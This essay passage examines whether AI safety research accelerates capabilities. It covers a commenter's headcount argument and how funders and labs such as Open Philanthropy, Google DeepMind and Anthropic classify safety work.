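A commenter on *The case for stopping AI safety research* argued for funding safety research even if most of it is worthless. By the commenter's rough estimate, more than ten times as many people work on building AGI or improving capabilities as on safety. If the two groups are equally able, even moving every safety researcher to full-time capabilities work would speed up capabilities by less than 10%.

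The race model gives a strong argument that safety research as a whole lowers risk on net. In a year, safety researchers produce 12 months of safety progress by definition, and they bring dangerous capability closer by at most 1.2 months. For the two effects to be equal, the average safety researcher would have to advance capabilities about ten times as much as the average capabilities researcher does.

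Ngo considers such headcounts very misleading because many people on the capabilities side work on narrow applications. If only a third of them advance general capabilities, the limit rises from 1.2 months to about 4, which still favours safety research. The assumption of equal ability is a bigger weakness. A few safety researchers developed RLHF, and one unusually influential discovery can outweigh many harmless projects. The argument also leaves out Soares's concern about serial time. Because it is about the total, a funder can't use it to decide which projects to reject.

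Other commenters wanted a narrower rule. One suggested focusing on problems that appear only in more powerful systems, since these are harder and less profitable to solve in the near term. Another replied that nobody yet knows what those problems are, and that studying them surely requires those systems.

### How funders and laboratories draw the line

Funders mostly classify research by topic, which is easy to administer. In February 2025, the foundation Open Philanthropy invited proposals for about $40 million of technical AI safety research and grouped the research areas under headings such as adversarial machine learning and model transparency. But a project on adversarial examples for text could fit under the first heading and still improve general capabilities.

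The Machine Intelligence Research Institute stopped funding technical safety research to concentrate on advocacy. According to a commenter on *The case for stopping AI safety research*, it thought the research could not produce results quickly enough to improve humanity's chances much. It did not object that the research also advanced capabilities.

Google DeepMind's 2025 plan for AGI safety distinguishes four kinds of risk, namely misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and focuses on technical measures against the first two. This classification makes it clear which risk a project is meant to reduce, but a method that reduces misalignment could still increase misuse.

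In 2023, Anthropic introduced an intermediate category, "alignment capabilities", for new ways to train helpful, honest and harmless models. It falls between capabilities research and "alignment science", which tests whether those methods really work. RLHF fits the intermediate category well. Anthropic reported that about 6% of its AI research computing in one week of July 2026 went to safety, but that figure depended on how it classified such work. Another company that counted all preference training as safety could report a much higher share for identical work.

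Laboratories also treat good behaviour as part of a model's quality. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) partly agrees that safety will improve along with other capabilities, because customers will pay for it once they use AI for critical tasks. But it warns that technical work on safety takes time, and that markets and institutions adapt more slowly than AI advances. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow the written specification of their intended behaviour. It considers this improvement too small for the higher stakes that come with greater capability, and lists adversarial robustness among the problems that developers haven't fully solved.
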